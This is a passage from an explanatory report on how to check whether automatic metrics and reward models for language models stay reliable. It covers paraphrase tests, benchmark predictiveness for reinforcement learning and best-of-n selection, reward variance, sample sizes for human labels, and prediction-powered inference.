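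Paraphrasing provides another test that needs no labels. If rewording two responses without changing their meaning reverses a reward model's ranking, one of the two rankings must be wrong. If this happens on 20% of pairs, the model's average error rate over the two versions is at least 10%. The rate may be higher, because the model can also rank a pair wrongly in both versions. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy fell on paraphrased and translated responses, so the test checks for a known weakness.

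For reward models, the most relevant texts are the responses of the language model that developers intend to train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on pairs of responses, varying the share of pairs that came from the language model to be trained. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses by other models.

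| Share of training prompts with the language model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback has the lowest accuracy on the responses it would score in training. The correct answers here came from another reward model, so the result doesn't directly measure agreement with people. It is still a clear reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on other models' responses.

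### What benchmark accuracy can forecast

Developers mostly choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human choices between responses from 20 language models.

The researchers had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to build a set of preferred and rejected responses, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. People compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

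Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. A reward model's pairwise accuracy on human choices best predicted the rating of the model trained with it, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of confidence did no better than accuracy. Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no predictive value. For these nine reward models, scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with people's ratings.

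Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. That makes sense, because training can exploit any weak spot, but nine models are too few to distinguish the two figures. The 95% confidence interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues chose the measure that produced it after comparing many.

The language models in this study learned from a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps generating new responses, so it has more chances to find the reward model's mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection. In its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, on mostly new prompts.

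The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well, with its scores correlating at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses across 113 reward models. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger models' responses differed too little. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to produce larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

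Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, a language model that scored 54.1 at the start. These are five of the runs. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their values cannot be compared with each other.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, highest benchmark score | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
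| Built on Tulu, two preference datasets | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu, low benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selection, yet training with it barely improved the language model. A reward model deliberately trained on reversed preferences did almost as well. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but only 0.21 without the worst reward model. As with translation systems, one very bad entry can make a weak test look predictive.

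Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same family as the language model it trains, and that its training prompts should resemble those used in reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks. The Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's original responses well in the best-of-16 test, so the problem probably arises later, as training changes the responses, or comes from the size of the rewards rather than their order.

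Razin and colleagues explain how the size of rewards can matter. Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average rewards more probable. If a reward model gives typical responses rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no push towards the best one. The relevant quantity is

reward variance = average of (reward of a response − average reward for that prompt)²

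The average is over responses that the language model is likely to write, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises the lower limit on training time tenfold. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem with low variance, because it uses only the order of the rewards.

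They also made an artificial reward model that was perfectly accurate but had very small gaps between its rewards. Over the same number of training passes, it produced less improvement than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the language model's responses correctly. After one pass, the correlation with improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one.

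Calculating reward variance requires no labels, only several sampled responses per prompt and rewards on a common scale. But low variance predicts slow learning, not a loss of agreement with people, and a reward model with high variance can still make serious mistakes. In the same study, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model. Training raised its scores the most, but without a matching rise in the independent measure of quality.

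A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the results of both selection and reinforcement learning.

### A small sample of human labels

None of these signs can replace asking people about some of the new texts, and a useful check can be fairly small. Suppose a reward model should rank 75% of pairs correctly and a developer wants to detect a fall to 65%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of pairs needed is

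n = (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² / (0.75 − 0.65)²

This gives about 156 pairs. With that many, an observed accuracy below about 68% would be a significant drop. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the size of the drop in accuracy. About 40 pairs are enough to detect a fall to 55%, while detecting a fall to 70% takes about 610.

The calculation assumes that the expected 75% is known exactly. If it also comes from a small sample, the developer needs about 330 pairs from each of the old and new distributions. The pairs should be sampled randomly, with one pair per prompt, since several pairs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts. If the developer plans to use the scorer for selection or training, the sample has to include responses produced after that step.

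A significant drop could still come from a harder test, so a second rater and a simple baseline are as useful here as in tests of metrics. If the scorer has degraded, the labels can also help retrain it, as 1,000 medical judgments did for COMET.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every text, while automatic scores cost little but may be biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines the two using prediction-powered inference.

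Suppose the aim is to find out how much better translation system A is than system B. People score both systems' translations of a small random sample of source segments, and a metric scores those and many more. The estimate is

estimated lead of A = H + λ × (M_new − M_rated)

H is A's average lead on the human-rated segments. M_rated is A's lead on the same segments according to the metric, and M_new is A's lead on the unrated segments, also according to the metric. The constant λ sets the metric's weight.

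For example, if people put A ahead by 2 points on 100 segments, and the metric puts it ahead by 3 on those segments and by 4 on 800 others, then with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 2.5. A's smaller metric lead on the rated segments suggests that they happened to be slightly unfavourable to A, and the formula corrects for that. If the metric overrates A by 3 points everywhere, the extra 3 points appear in both M_new and M_rated and cancel out.

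The best λ depends on how closely the human and metric leads follow each other from segment to segment. If ρ is their correlation and there are far more unrated segments than rated ones, then

share of human labels saved ≈ ρ²

A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and one of 0.3 saves 9%. λ should be close to 0 for a useless metric, which leaves the ordinary human estimate. Even a metric that consistently ranks translations backwards can save labels, because λ can be negative.

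Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. When they used only the prompted judge GEMBA, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the combined method, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

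With very few ratings, the standard significance test can give too many false positives. The recommended alternative is a permutation test, which does not assume the estimate is normally distributed. It is usually better to have people rate both systems on the same segments, because rating different segments raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

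The method keeps a metric's bias from skewing the comparison, but doesn't correct the metric's individual scores. The rated and unrated segments must also come from the same distribution, so old ratings of news can't correct a metric on medical text. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested only translation, though they expect the method to work wherever people and a scorer both rate single outputs. To estimate whether a newly trained chatbot is better than the old one, a developer could replace the metric with a reward model and use human ratings of both chatbots' answers.

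### Which check suits which failure

The table rates the evidence for each failure pattern. "Strong" means several studies with human ratings or unambiguous test cases agree. "Moderate" means there is one careful study, or several in which other factors also changed. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect or has another likely explanation.

| Failure pattern | Evidence in learned metrics | Evidence in reward models | Best available signal |
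|---|---|---|---|
| New subject | Moderate | Moderate | Human labels on the new subject, with a simple metric or rule as a baseline |
| New language, dialect or script | Moderate | Moderate | A language identifier, then human labels for each language |
| Empty, nonsensical or wrong-language output scored too high | Strong | Weak | Deliberately bad outputs mixed with good ones |
| Worse judgment between two good outputs | Weak, since range restriction explains much of it | Weak | Human labels on close pairs, with a second rater |
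| Reliance on length, style or fluency | Moderate | Strong | Rewrites that change only the style, and scoring without the source or prompt |
| Overrating of outputs selected or trained to score well | Strong | Moderate, with human ratings mainly for summaries | Human labels on the optimized outputs, prompted by a rise in score that an unrelated scorer does not share |
| New raters who want something different | Weak | Moderate | Labels from the new group of people |
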